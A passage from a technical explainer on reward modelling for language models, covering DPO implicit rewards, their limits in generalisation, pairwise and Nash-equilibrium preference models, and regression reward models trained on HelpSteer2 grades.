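The loss depends only on the margin between the two rewards, so it can fall even as the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose that later in training the policy's log-probabilities are −53 for the chosen response and −80 for the rejected one. The rewards are now −0.3 and −2.5, the margin has grown to 2.2, the predicted probability has risen to 0.90 and the loss has fallen to 0.11. But the policy is about 20 times less likely than the reference model to write the chosen response. The probability taken from these two responses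 has gone to others, possibly ones no rater saw.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which, in practice, the magnitude of implicit rewards grew towards infinity and even preferred responses often ended up with almost no probability. A DPO model can therefore rank its training pairs correctly and still generate poor answers.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

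The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward have the same ideal solution. Yang and colleagues argue that this needs a further condition. Let δ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. For the optimal RLHF policy,

$$\delta^\star=\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, $\delta^\star$ is negative. With a reward gap of 0.5 and β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference model gives the rejected response 1,000 times the probability of the chosen one, the optimal policy still gives it almost 7 times the probability. Yang and colleagues claim that RLHF and DPO are equivalent only if $\delta^\star$ is positive for every pair in the data, because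 the DPO loss keeps falling as δ grows, whereas the RLHF optimum stays at $\delta^\star$.

That reasoning applies to a pair with a single label. An explicit Bradley-Terry model also fits such a pair best with an infinite reward gap, so RLHF on the fitted scores would have no finite optimum either. The optimum is finite if many raters label each pair and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. With a reward gap of 0.5, for example, 62% pick the first response and 38% the second. Averaged over these labels, the DPO loss is lowest at an implicit margin of exactly 0.5, which puts δ at $\delta^\star$, whether that is positive or negative. The condition is therefore too strong as a test of equivalence, but it does identify the pairs on which both methods, at their shared optimum, leave the policy more likely to write the response that raters rejected.

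Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs in a widely used preference dataset are of this kind for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β at 0.1. The rewards shifted δ by only 0.20 on average, while the standard deviation of $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ was 46.69. Much of that spread probably comes from length, because every extra token lowers a response's log-probability, so δ can be negative just because the better answer was longer.

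The argument about optimisation is stronger. A pair that starts with $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ at −47 must reach an implicit margin of 4.7 before the policy assigns the two responses equal probability. By then, the probability that the implicit rewards give to the wrong order, which scales the gradient, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.009, so training on that pair has almost stopped while the policy still favours the rejected response.

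To test how much the reference model matters, the researchers deliberately weakened one by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then trained it on the remaining pairs with either DPO or their own method, which adds a margin based on the reference model's probabilities. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model, DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, while the margin method's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. With the ordinary reference model, the two methods were much closer, at 25.1% and 26.6%, though a different judge graded those runs. The comparison shows that DPO does badly from a poor starting point, but it doesn't include an RLHF policy, so it can't show whether RLHF would do better.

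Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that produced the dataset's responses as the reference. If it isn't available, they fine-tune a substitute on the chosen responses. Comparisons determine a policy's relative probabilities only for responses they link, directly or through a chain of other comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore require a connected set of comparisons for each prompt to infer that two policies match from their agreement on pairs. A typical dataset has one pair per prompt and one label per pair, so equivalence at the optimum doesn't determine how either method scores a new response.

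### Training on the score returns the same policy

One might hope to improve a DPO policy by treating its implicit reward as an ordinary reward and running PPO. With the same β and the same reference model, the best possible result is the policy one already has. Substituting the implicit reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)=\pi(y\mid x).$$

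This holds for every prompt, including prompts outside the training data. In the worked example, the chosen response has an implicit reward of 0.8 and a KL penalty of 0.8. The reward minus the penalty is zero for every response, so optimizing this difference does not change the policy.

Halving β squares each probability ratio between the policy and the reference model, which moves the policy further in the same direction. Replacing the reference model with a second model, whose probabilities are $\pi_2$, gives an optimum proportional to $\pi_2(y\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which applies the first policy's shift to the second model. The score can also be used to pick the best of several responses from another model, with no further training.

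Developers also use the score to label responses to new prompts, a procedure called iterative DPO. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They first trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat responses that GPT-4 had compared. The policy then wrote eight responses to each new prompt, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a new training pair. Keeping only the extremes and treating each label as certain can move the policy beyond the one that produced the scores.

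The first round of DPO raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two more rounds with the implicit reward raised it to 11.0% and then 11.1%. Using a separate Bradley-Terry model, trained on the same original comparisons as the implicit reward, for those two rounds raised it to 13.6% and then 13.9%. The implicit reward added far less, though this is one small model on one benchmark.

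### Scores for single steps and tokens

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is everything in the response before token $t$. Each token has a share of the score, and adding the shares within one step of a mathematical solution gives a reward for that step. Suppose β is 0.05 and the policy assigns the first step of a solution twice the probability that the reference model does, the second step three times and the third step one-twentieth. The step rewards are 0.03, 0.05 and −0.15, which suggests that the solution goes wrong at the third step.

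A reward model that scores each step is called a process reward model. Building one normally requires step labels, which are expensive. One automatic method, Math-Shepherd, samples several continuations from each step and checks how many reach the right answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, show that labels on whole responses are enough if the model has the log-ratio form. They define $q_t$ as the sum of the token rewards up to token $t$ and prove that

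$$q_t=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\,\big|\,y_{\le t}\big].$$

The average is over the reference model's possible continuations of the response. The result holds because $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response, which is the ratio for the text so far times the ratio for the continuation. The continuation's ratio averages to one under the reference model, so only the ratio for the text so far remains.

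The running total $q_t$ therefore forecasts the final reward, and a step's reward is the change in that forecast. The forecast lies between the average final reward and the highest possible one, approaching the average when β is large and the maximum when β is small. But the identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, so it guarantees only that the step scores are consistent with the total, whose accuracy depends on training.

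Yuan and colleagues tested the scores on mathematics. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight solutions to each of about 33,000 problems and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. DPO needs both a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, but the log-ratio can also be trained with a standard classification loss, in which $\sigma(\hat r)$ predicts whether a solution is correct. This loss can use problems that have only one solution.

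The researchers then used the scores for best-of-n sampling with 4, 16 and 64 solutions from three language models, judging each solution by its lowest step reward. A single attempt solved 39.1% of the test problems on average across the three models. The DPO scorer raised this to 50.4% and the classification version to 48.4%. Math-Shepherd, trained on the same problems and solutions, reached 47.8% but needed 38.8 times as much computation as the classification version for data collection and training. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the DPO scorer did not improve its results, although those labels are noisy.

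Part of the improvement didn't come from this training, because scoring solutions by their plain log-probabilities under the original Llama model already gave 45.8%. This is also why leaving out the reference model when scoring did not consistently reduce accuracy. Leaving it out saves the compute of running a second model, but Yuan and colleagues expect accuracy to hold up mainly when the starting model has already been through preference training.

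The trained scorers are also language models, so Yuan and colleagues had them solve the problems directly:

| Training loss | Average accuracy when choosing solutions | Accuracy when solving problems itself |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama model) | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| NCA | 49.4% | 35.6% |
| Classification | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| KTO | 45.7% | 46.6% |

NCA and KTO are alternatives to the DPO loss that use the same log-ratio. Of the three, DPO produced the model that was best at scoring responses but worst at solving problems. This fits the earlier observation that the margin can grow while good responses become less likely.

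Step scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, a method that trains a separate implicit scorer during the run. The current policy generates several solutions to each problem, a checker marks the final answers, and the scorer is trained on those marks. PRIME then combines the scorer's token rewards with the checker's marks and compares each solution with the others for the same problem. The result about recovering the same policy does not apply here, because the scorer is a different model from the policy and keeps learning from new solutions.

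*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents, which act in several steps and observe the result of each one. Its scorer is trained with a DPO-style loss on pairs of complete attempts at the same task, using a recent copy of the policy as the reference model. Unlike PRIME, which handles only outcomes that are right or wrong, this method requires only a ranking of which attempt went better. Liu and colleagues caution that step rewards are less clearly useful in reinforcement learning than in choosing among finished answers, because a policy can learn to exploit noisy step scores.

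### Accuracy on new responses

DPO and a scalar head fit the same formula to the same labels, but Lin and colleagues found that the scalar head usually ranked responses more accurately on datasets it wasn't trained on. They compared the two using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, training on one of three preference datasets at a time and testing on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five others. On the held-out pairs, the two were about even, with the scalar head more accurate in 52% of runs. On the other datasets, the scalar head was more accurate in over 90% of runs, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

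With a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit reward model on held-out pairs (75.3% against 71.7%) but less accurate on the other datasets (66.3% against 68.3%), so a weaker fit to the training data doesn't explain the gap. Lin and colleagues also changed the type of prompt and the source of the responses separately, and the implicit reward did worse under both changes. But after training on Chatbot Arena conversations, it was about a percentage point more accurate on two of the other datasets.

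In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues looked for the cause. They trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss for each kind. They trained some on UltraFeedback and others on RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. They then tested changes of wording separately from changes of subject. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish, and the new subjects were mathematics and code. For those trained on RewardMATH, the new wording came from a second mathematics dataset, and the new subjects were chat and code.

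| Training data | Test | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | held-out pairs | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | new wording | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | new subjects | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | held-out pairs | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | new wording | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | new subjects | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The implicit reward is much more sensitive to wording than the scalar head. After training on mathematics, it was nearly perfect on solutions from the same dataset but close to chance on solutions from another. On new subjects, it did better than the scalar head after training on chat, while both were close to chance after training on mathematics. Razin and colleagues suggest that it also did worse on UltraFeedback's held-out pairs because new chat responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. Lin and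 colleagues found a gap of less than 3 points on the same dataset with other models and training settings, so its size depends on the set-up.

The scalar heads also produced larger reward margins in every row, relative to the spread of each model's scores, which matters for policy training.

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of wording. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four chosen responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed, then trained both kinds of reward model on them. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the scalar head's accuracy stayed at 1.0, while the implicit reward's fell to about 0.02, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The implicit reward almost always ranked paraphrased disagreement above paraphrased agreement.

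### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

Razin and colleagues found evidence against a common explanation for the gap. The explanation is that DPO trains a single model both to generate good answers and to recognise them, so its scores should suffer on tasks where generating is harder. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no fast general method for finding one is known. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of valid and invalid routes. The implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the scalar head, even though the DPO model never generated a valid route.

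This result is consistent with the theory. The implicit reward measures a change in probability, so a response with a high reward can still be very unlikely. To score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, the policy needs to raise the total probability of correct responses by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 0.5 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 148. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the policy can rank all responses correctly by this margin and still write a correct answer less than once in a billion attempts.

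Razin and colleagues' own explanation comes from working out how one training step on a pair changes the score of a different response. For a scalar head, the change in score is

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_c}-h_{x,y_r}\big\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is the probability that the model gave to the wrong order, and $h$ is the language model's internal representation of a prompt and response. The new response gains if its representation is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. Language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar representations, so a paraphrase of the chosen response gains too.

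The implicit reward's change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. For a token $a$ in the new response and a token $b$ in the chosen one, the coefficient is

$$\rho=\mathbf{1}[a=b]-\pi(a\mid \text{context of }b)-\pi(b\mid\text{context of }a)+\sum_v \pi(v\mid\text{context of }a)\,\pi(v\mid\text{context of }b),$$

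where the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in both contexts the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.4 and one other word 0.1. If the chosen response uses "Yes", the coefficient for "Yes" in a new response is 0.42, but the coefficient for "Sure" is −0.48. The two words compete for the same place in the sentence, so making one more likely makes the other less likely. A paraphrase consists largely of such competitors. Training can therefore lower the score of a response that means the same as the chosen one, and by the same mechanism raise the score of one that means the same as the rejected one.

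This analysis treats the internal representations as fixed, so training changes only the scalar head or the layer that turns representations into word probabilities. It also ignores effects that become negligible at small learning rates. A further theorem assumes that all training responses are single tokens and that both kinds of model can fit the data perfectly. Under these conditions, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of tokens absent from the training data stays at exactly 0.5 throughout training. For example, training on a preference for "Yes" over "No" does not help it rank "Sure" above "Never". A model with a scalar head can learn that ranking from the same training if its representations already separate words of agreement from words of disagreement.

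Real responses are longer, and developers usually train all the weights. Razin and colleagues used longer responses and trained all the weights in their experiments, and the results still matched the predictions about wording. They also ruled out two other differences between the models as causes of the implicit reward's weakness. Scalar heads trained on the representations of every token, rather than only the last, did not show the weakness, and removing the reference model from the implicit reward did not eliminate it.

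The theory doesn't explain why the implicit reward did better on mathematics and code after training on chat. Razin and colleagues leave open whether it reliably does better in some settings. Until someone identifies such settings, a developer using a DPO model as a scorer has to test it on responses from the models it will score, because a scorer that is accurate on the original wording can become inaccurate when the responses are paraphrased.

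## Pairwise preference models, which read two responses together

A pairwise preference model reads both responses in one pass, so it can compare them directly, which Bradley-Terry models and DPO rewards cannot do. It can also represent preferences that no set of scores can reproduce, such as a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. However, it requires more computation and an extra step to turn comparisons into a reward.

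### Two ways to get the probability

PairRM is a small open model with a classification head. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) introduced it to pick the best of 11 language models' answers to the same prompt. Its input is one sequence containing the prompt and two responses, each preceded by a special marker. A 400-million-parameter language model processes the sequence, and a small network converts its representations of the markers into one number for each response. The difference between the numbers is the model's confidence that the first response is better, and the logistic function can turn it into a probability. These numbers are not Bradley-Terry scores, because a response's number can change when it is paired with a different response.

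The alternative keeps the language model's own output layer and trains it to answer "A" or "B". In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built such a model from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. They calculate the probability that the first response wins by dividing the probability of "A" by the combined probability of "A" and "B". If the model gives "A" 0.6 and "B" 0.2, the result is 0.75. An off-the-shelf chat model can already choose between two responses, so in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) suggest starting from its answers and refining them with human comparisons.

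### Swapping the responses can change the answer

Most language models process text from left to right, so only the second response's representation can draw on the other response. The model also encodes each token's position. Swapping the two responses therefore changes the computation and sometimes the winner, a problem LLM judges share.

Both projects shuffled the order of the responses during training so that position carried no information about the label. After this training, PairRM preferred the same response in more than 90% of cases when Jiang and colleagues swapped the order. However, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* describes the output of such models as still highly asymmetric.

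Running the model on both orders and averaging the log odds further reduces position bias. Suppose the log odds in A's favour are 1.8 when A comes first (a probability of 0.86) and 0.2 when it comes second (0.55). The average is 1.0, or a probability of 0.73. If coming first always adds the same amount to a response's log odds (here 0.8), averaging removes the effect exactly. If the effect varies from pair to pair, some error remains, but the probability that A is better and the probability that B is better always add up to one.

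### Ranking many responses is expensive

A scalar model needs one pass per response, so ranking eight responses takes eight passes. A pairwise model that compares all pairs in both orders needs $n(n-1)$ passes, which is 56 for eight responses and 4,032 for 64. Each pass is also longer, because it covers two responses.

Jiang and colleagues offer a shortcut that keeps the best response so far and compares it with the next one. Eight responses then need 7 comparisons, or 14 passes. On news summaries, the shortcut raised word overlap with reference summaries from 44.56 to 47.29, while comparing all pairs raised it to 47.39. But the shortcut can fail badly when preferences form a cycle. With three responses in a cycle, the last one compared always wins, because it beats the winner of the first comparison.

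Dong and colleagues trained a pairwise model but didn't use it to train their policy, partly because of the compute it would need. Each round of training had 20,000 prompts with 16 responses each. Scoring them takes 320,000 passes with a scalar model and 4.8 million with a pairwise model that compares every pair both ways. They also wanted to subtract a penalty for length, which is easier with a score. When a developer needs a label for only two responses, the difference in compute mostly disappears. Dong and colleagues cite a project that used the 0.4-billion-parameter PairRM to label pairs for repeated rounds of DPO. The resulting policy reached a length-corrected win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2.

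### What reading both responses adds

Jiang and colleagues argue that good responses often differ only slightly, and that even people struggle to judge them without seeing them side by side. They tested this by comparing several rankers' rankings of the 11 models' answers with ChatGPT's pairwise rankings. PairRM reached a correlation of 0.47, and the best ranker that scored responses separately reached 0.41. The response PairRM picked had an average rank of 3.2, compared with 3.9 for always using the best single model. PairRM learned from BARTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer, and ChatGPT provided the test rankings, so neither the training nor the test involved human raters.

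Dong and colleagues compared pairwise models with Bradley-Terry models more closely by training both from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on the same data. They tested them on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known preferred responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model ranked correctly, and the same figure for the original model when it was only prompted.

| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
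|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no preference training | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| Bradley-Terry | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Pairwise preference model | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

The pairwise model had an error rate of 5.3% on reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, compared with 13.6% for the Bradley-Terry model. Their error rates were close in the other categories. A plausible explanation for the gain on reasoning is that two solutions to the same problem often diverge at a particular step, and a model that reads both can look for that step. However, the pairwise model also kept its original output layer while the Bradley-Terry model got a new scalar head, and the two used different learning rates and batch sizes, so the experiment can't separate these causes. The pairwise model's ability to represent preference cycles doesn't explain the gain, because the benchmark has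 one fixed winner per pair and doesn't measure that ability.

### A cycle that no score can represent

Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and C to A 70% of the time. Each response wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, so its average win rate is 50%. A fitted Bradley-Terry model must match these averages, as explained earlier, and only equal scores do so. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, with an average loss of 0.693. A pairwise model can predict the 70% preference in each pair and reach 0.611, the lowest possible loss when raters are this divided.

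That calculation assumes equal numbers of comparisons for the three pairs. If the dataset has twice as many comparisons between A and B as between each of the other pairs, the fitted scores become 0.16 for A, 0 for C and −0.16 for B. A ranks first, and the model predicts that A beats C 54% of the time, although A loses to C 70% of the time.

Bradley-Terry scores depend on the mix of pairs in the training data, and Munos and colleagues see this as a general weakness of scores. A pairwise model estimates each pair's probability directly, and they describe it as essentially independent of how often each pair appears. This is true with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, but with a real dataset the model still learns more about the kinds of pairs it sees most.

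### How often preferences cycle

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. If one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this paradox to show that three labellers are enough to produce preferences that no reward model can reproduce. It also proves that a score can reproduce a set of preferences if and only if they are transitive.

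If every rater is consistent, the three majorities in such a cycle average at most 67%, because any single ranking satisfies at most two of the three preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The 70% cycle above therefore requires some people whose own preferences are cyclic. Munos and colleagues note that psychologists have long debated whether individuals have such preferences.

It is unclear how often human preferences between chatbot responses cycle, and some of the evidence is about language models rather than people. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) looked for cycles in the judgements of LLaMA 3 models, varying the order of the responses to reduce position effects. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that apparent cycles in a model's preferences can come from mixing several consistent orderings, much as in the Condorcet paradox.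 If human cycles have the same origin, they are a form of the hidden disagreement discussed earlier, and recording who made each choice might explain them better than a more flexible model of average preferences would.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

Policy training needs a number for each response. The simplest choice is the response's average win rate against a set of other responses, such as several samples from the policy. The result then depends on the opponents:

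| Opponents | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A 60%, B 20%, C 20% | 50% | 42% | 58% |
| always A | 50% | 30% | 70% |

With balanced opponents, all three rewards are equal, so training does not favour any of the responses. With a fixed set of opponents, the average win rate is an ordinary score, and maximising it finds the response that wins most often against that set. For example, a policy trained only against A learns to answer C, which loses to B 70% of the time.

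Munos and colleagues point out that maximising win rate differs from maximising a Bradley-Terry score, even when preferences contain no cycles. Suppose a change to the policy raises the score of one response in three by 6 points and lowers the other two by 2 points each. The average score rises by 0.67, but the new policy wins only 41% of comparisons with the old one, because each comparison counts as at most one win, however large the improvement in score.

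### A policy that no other policy beats

Nash learning avoids the choice of opponents by making the opponent part of the problem. Munos and colleagues define one policy's win rate against another as the average probability that its response wins, and look for

$$\pi^\star=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

A pairwise preference model can define a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Because the game is symmetric, no policy can win more than half of its comparisons with the equilibrium policy $\pi^\star$.

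The 70% cycle has an exact solution. If a policy answers A, B and C with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, then response C's win rate against it is

$$0.5+0.2\,(p_A-p_B),$$

and the formulas for A and B have the same form, with $p_B-p_C$ and $p_C-p_A$ in the brackets. To keep all three at or below 50%, the policy must satisfy $p_A\le p_B\le p_C\le p_A$, so it must give each response a probability of one third. Every response then wins exactly half the time against it.

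Munos and colleagues argue that this suits a diverse population better than a reward model does. In their example, the combined preferences of three groups of raters, nearly equal in size, form a cycle among three responses. The Nash policy gives each response close to a third of the probability, and small changes in the groups' sizes shift these shares only slightly. A policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry score picks a single response and can switch to another when the sizes change.

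The example is less general than it looks. Its score differences are tiny, so an RLHF policy with a normal KL penalty would hardly move from the reference model. Nash learning also preserves variety only where preferences form a cycle. If 51% of raters prefer one of two responses, the unpenalised Nash policy gives that response every time. Nash learning is a different voting rule from Bradley-Terry, and it can also leave some raters with a response they dislike. In the earlier example where 60% of raters put A first and 40% put it last, the unpenalised Nash policy always answers A, whereas the Bradley-Terry model preferred B, which nobody ranks last.

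### Finding the equilibrium by self-play

In practice, the policy plays against versions of itself. In the widely used method SPPO, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, give the ideal update as

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Responses that beat the current policy more often gain probability. In the cycle, a policy that favours A moves towards C. Once C is common, B does best, and after that A again. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, explain that plain self-play can circle the equilibrium in this way without reaching it. The average of all the policies along the way does converge, but using that average means storing many copies of a large language model.

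Several methods try to make the last policy converge instead. Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD uses an opponent that blends the current policy with the initial one. It converges to the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty, which can differ from the equilibrium of the original game. Wang and colleagues also solve a penalised game, then make the resulting policy the new reference model and opponent, and repeat. They prove that this sequence approaches the original game's equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple self-play method equivalent to online IPO (a relative of DPO) also converges. The paper also identifies a possible instability, which it addresses by placing the self-play updates inside a more stable outer procedure.

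Wang and colleagues tested their method on safety prompts with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. GPT-4o preferred the trained policy to the starting model in 51.8% of cases after one round, 69.9% after two and 79.5% after three. A policy trained on as many prompts without self-play won only 30.1%, lost 15.7% and tied the rest, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to a fixed opponent. Part of the gain from self-play may simply come from replacing the reference model each round, which lets the policy move further from where it started. In a separate run, keeping the reference model fixed made the results clearly worse.

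### Comparing responses without reading them together

The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, can represent cycles at nearly the cost of a scalar model. It reads each response separately, like a Bradley-Terry model, but outputs a list of numbers (an embedding) instead of a single score. A fixed formula then compares any two embeddings. In the simplest version, each embedding is a point on a circle with angle $\theta$, and the log odds that A beats B are

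$$s(A\succ B)=\lambda\,\sin(\theta_A-\theta_B),$$

where the model computes the scale $\lambda$ from the prompt. Placing A at 240°, B at 120° and C at 0° makes each response beat the next by the same amount. With $\lambda=0.98$, the log odds are 0.85 and every win rate in the cycle is 70%.

The full model uses several circles. In matrix form, the score is $v_A^\top D R D\,v_B$, where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the embeddings, $D$ contains the scales and $R$ is skew-symmetric (transposing it flips its sign). Swapping the responses therefore flips the sign of the score exactly, so order effects disappear. With enough dimensions, the formula can represent any table of pairwise preferences. If the lengths of the embeddings are free to vary, it also includes Bradley-Terry as a special case, in which a response with score $r$ has the embedding $(r,1)$. Embedding eight responses takes eight passes, and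 all the comparisons are then simple arithmetic.

The researchers built test cycles from UltraFeedback responses, which have separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, by switching between the qualities. A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness and C beat A on honesty. On four such datasets, with 216 to 363 examples each, the General Preference Model was 100% accurate and Bradley-Terry models were between 50.0% and 62.9% accurate. Any ranking of three responses in a cycle gets at most two of the three pairs right, so 62.9% is close to the best a score can do, though the paper compares the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing. The test pairs came from the training examples, and training lasted 50 passes over the data, so the result shows that the model can represent cycles, but not that it can predict them for new prompts.

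On RewardBench, the General Preference Model averaged 91.9% and Bradley-Terry 90.6% when both were built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the averages were 82.3% and 74.9%. The General Preference Model's scores are its best from four embedding sizes. At 8 billion parameters, its best version scored 5 points higher than Bradley-Terry on chat and 1 point lower on reasoning, roughly the reverse of Dong and colleagues' result. This fits the idea that their gain on reasoning came from reading both solutions together, which the General Preference Model doesn't do. However, the two studies used different data, and Bradley-Terry already scored 96.5% on reasoning here.

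The researchers also trained policies with both kinds of model, using SPPO and their own variant, which averages log odds instead of win probabilities. Policies trained with the General Preference Model had a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all 12 comparisons, which covered two model sizes, two methods and three rounds. After correction for length, they were ahead in only 2. In one third-round comparison, using the 2-billion-parameter models and SPPO, the General Preference Model policy had a raw win rate of 45.6% against 42.1%, but a corrected rate of 36.1% against 40.0%. Policies trained with the General Preference Model also wrote longer answers, averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969 in the most extreme case. The researchers suggest that the model may rate thorough answers higher when they cover several aspects of a prompt. The corrected win rates give little evidence that the answers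 were better in other ways.

### Adding a score back

Huang and colleagues point out that a single circle cannot represent a fourth response, D, that beats A, B and C when those three form a cycle. A response on the circle beats only those within the half-circle on one side of it, and three points spaced 120° apart never fit into one half-circle. Representing D therefore takes at least four dimensions. For any fixed number of dimensions, some longer cycle cannot be represented together with a response that beats all its members.

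Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score to the embeddings:

$$s(A\succ B)=r_A-r_B+v_A^\top W v_B,$$

where $W$ is skew-symmetric. In the example, the cyclic part is never larger than 0.98, so giving D a score 3 points above the others ensures log odds of at least 2.02, or an 88% chance of beating each one. On constructed data with a dominant response and a cycle, this model learned which response was dominant faster than the General Preference Model and ended up more accurate.

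The differences are much smaller on ordinary preference data. In most of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, a model has to pick the best of four responses. The table shows average accuracy, using the better of two embedding sizes for the last two models.

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

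At 8 billion parameters, the General Preference Model no longer has an advantage over Bradley-Terry. The hybrid model's lead of 0.9 points is about as large as the effect of minor design choices. For example, letting the embeddings vary in length lowered its average by 1.0 points at one embedding size and raised it by 0.6 at the other.

The hybrid model did better as a training signal. Huang and colleagues combined it with a form of self-play that uses only the score in the first round and then phases in the cyclic part. With the 2-billion-parameter preference models, three rounds of training produced a policy that won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. SPPO policies won 42.1% when trained with the General Preference Model and 40.9% when trained with Bradley-Terry. On AlpacaEval 2, the hybrid policy's length-corrected win rate was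 44.75%, of which the new schedule accounted for 1.75 points.

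## Regression models, which learn a score from ratings

Regression reward models learn from ratings, which grade each response on a fixed scale. Unlike comparison labels, ratings show whether each response was good.

### Fitting scalar heads to grades

The best-known public grades come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 raters graded two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. They graded each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people graded each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The team kept the three grades that agreed most closely.

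The reward model is a language model with five scalar heads, one for each attribute, which read its internal representation at the end of the response. Training minimises the squared error

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{5}(\hat s_i-s_i)^2,$$

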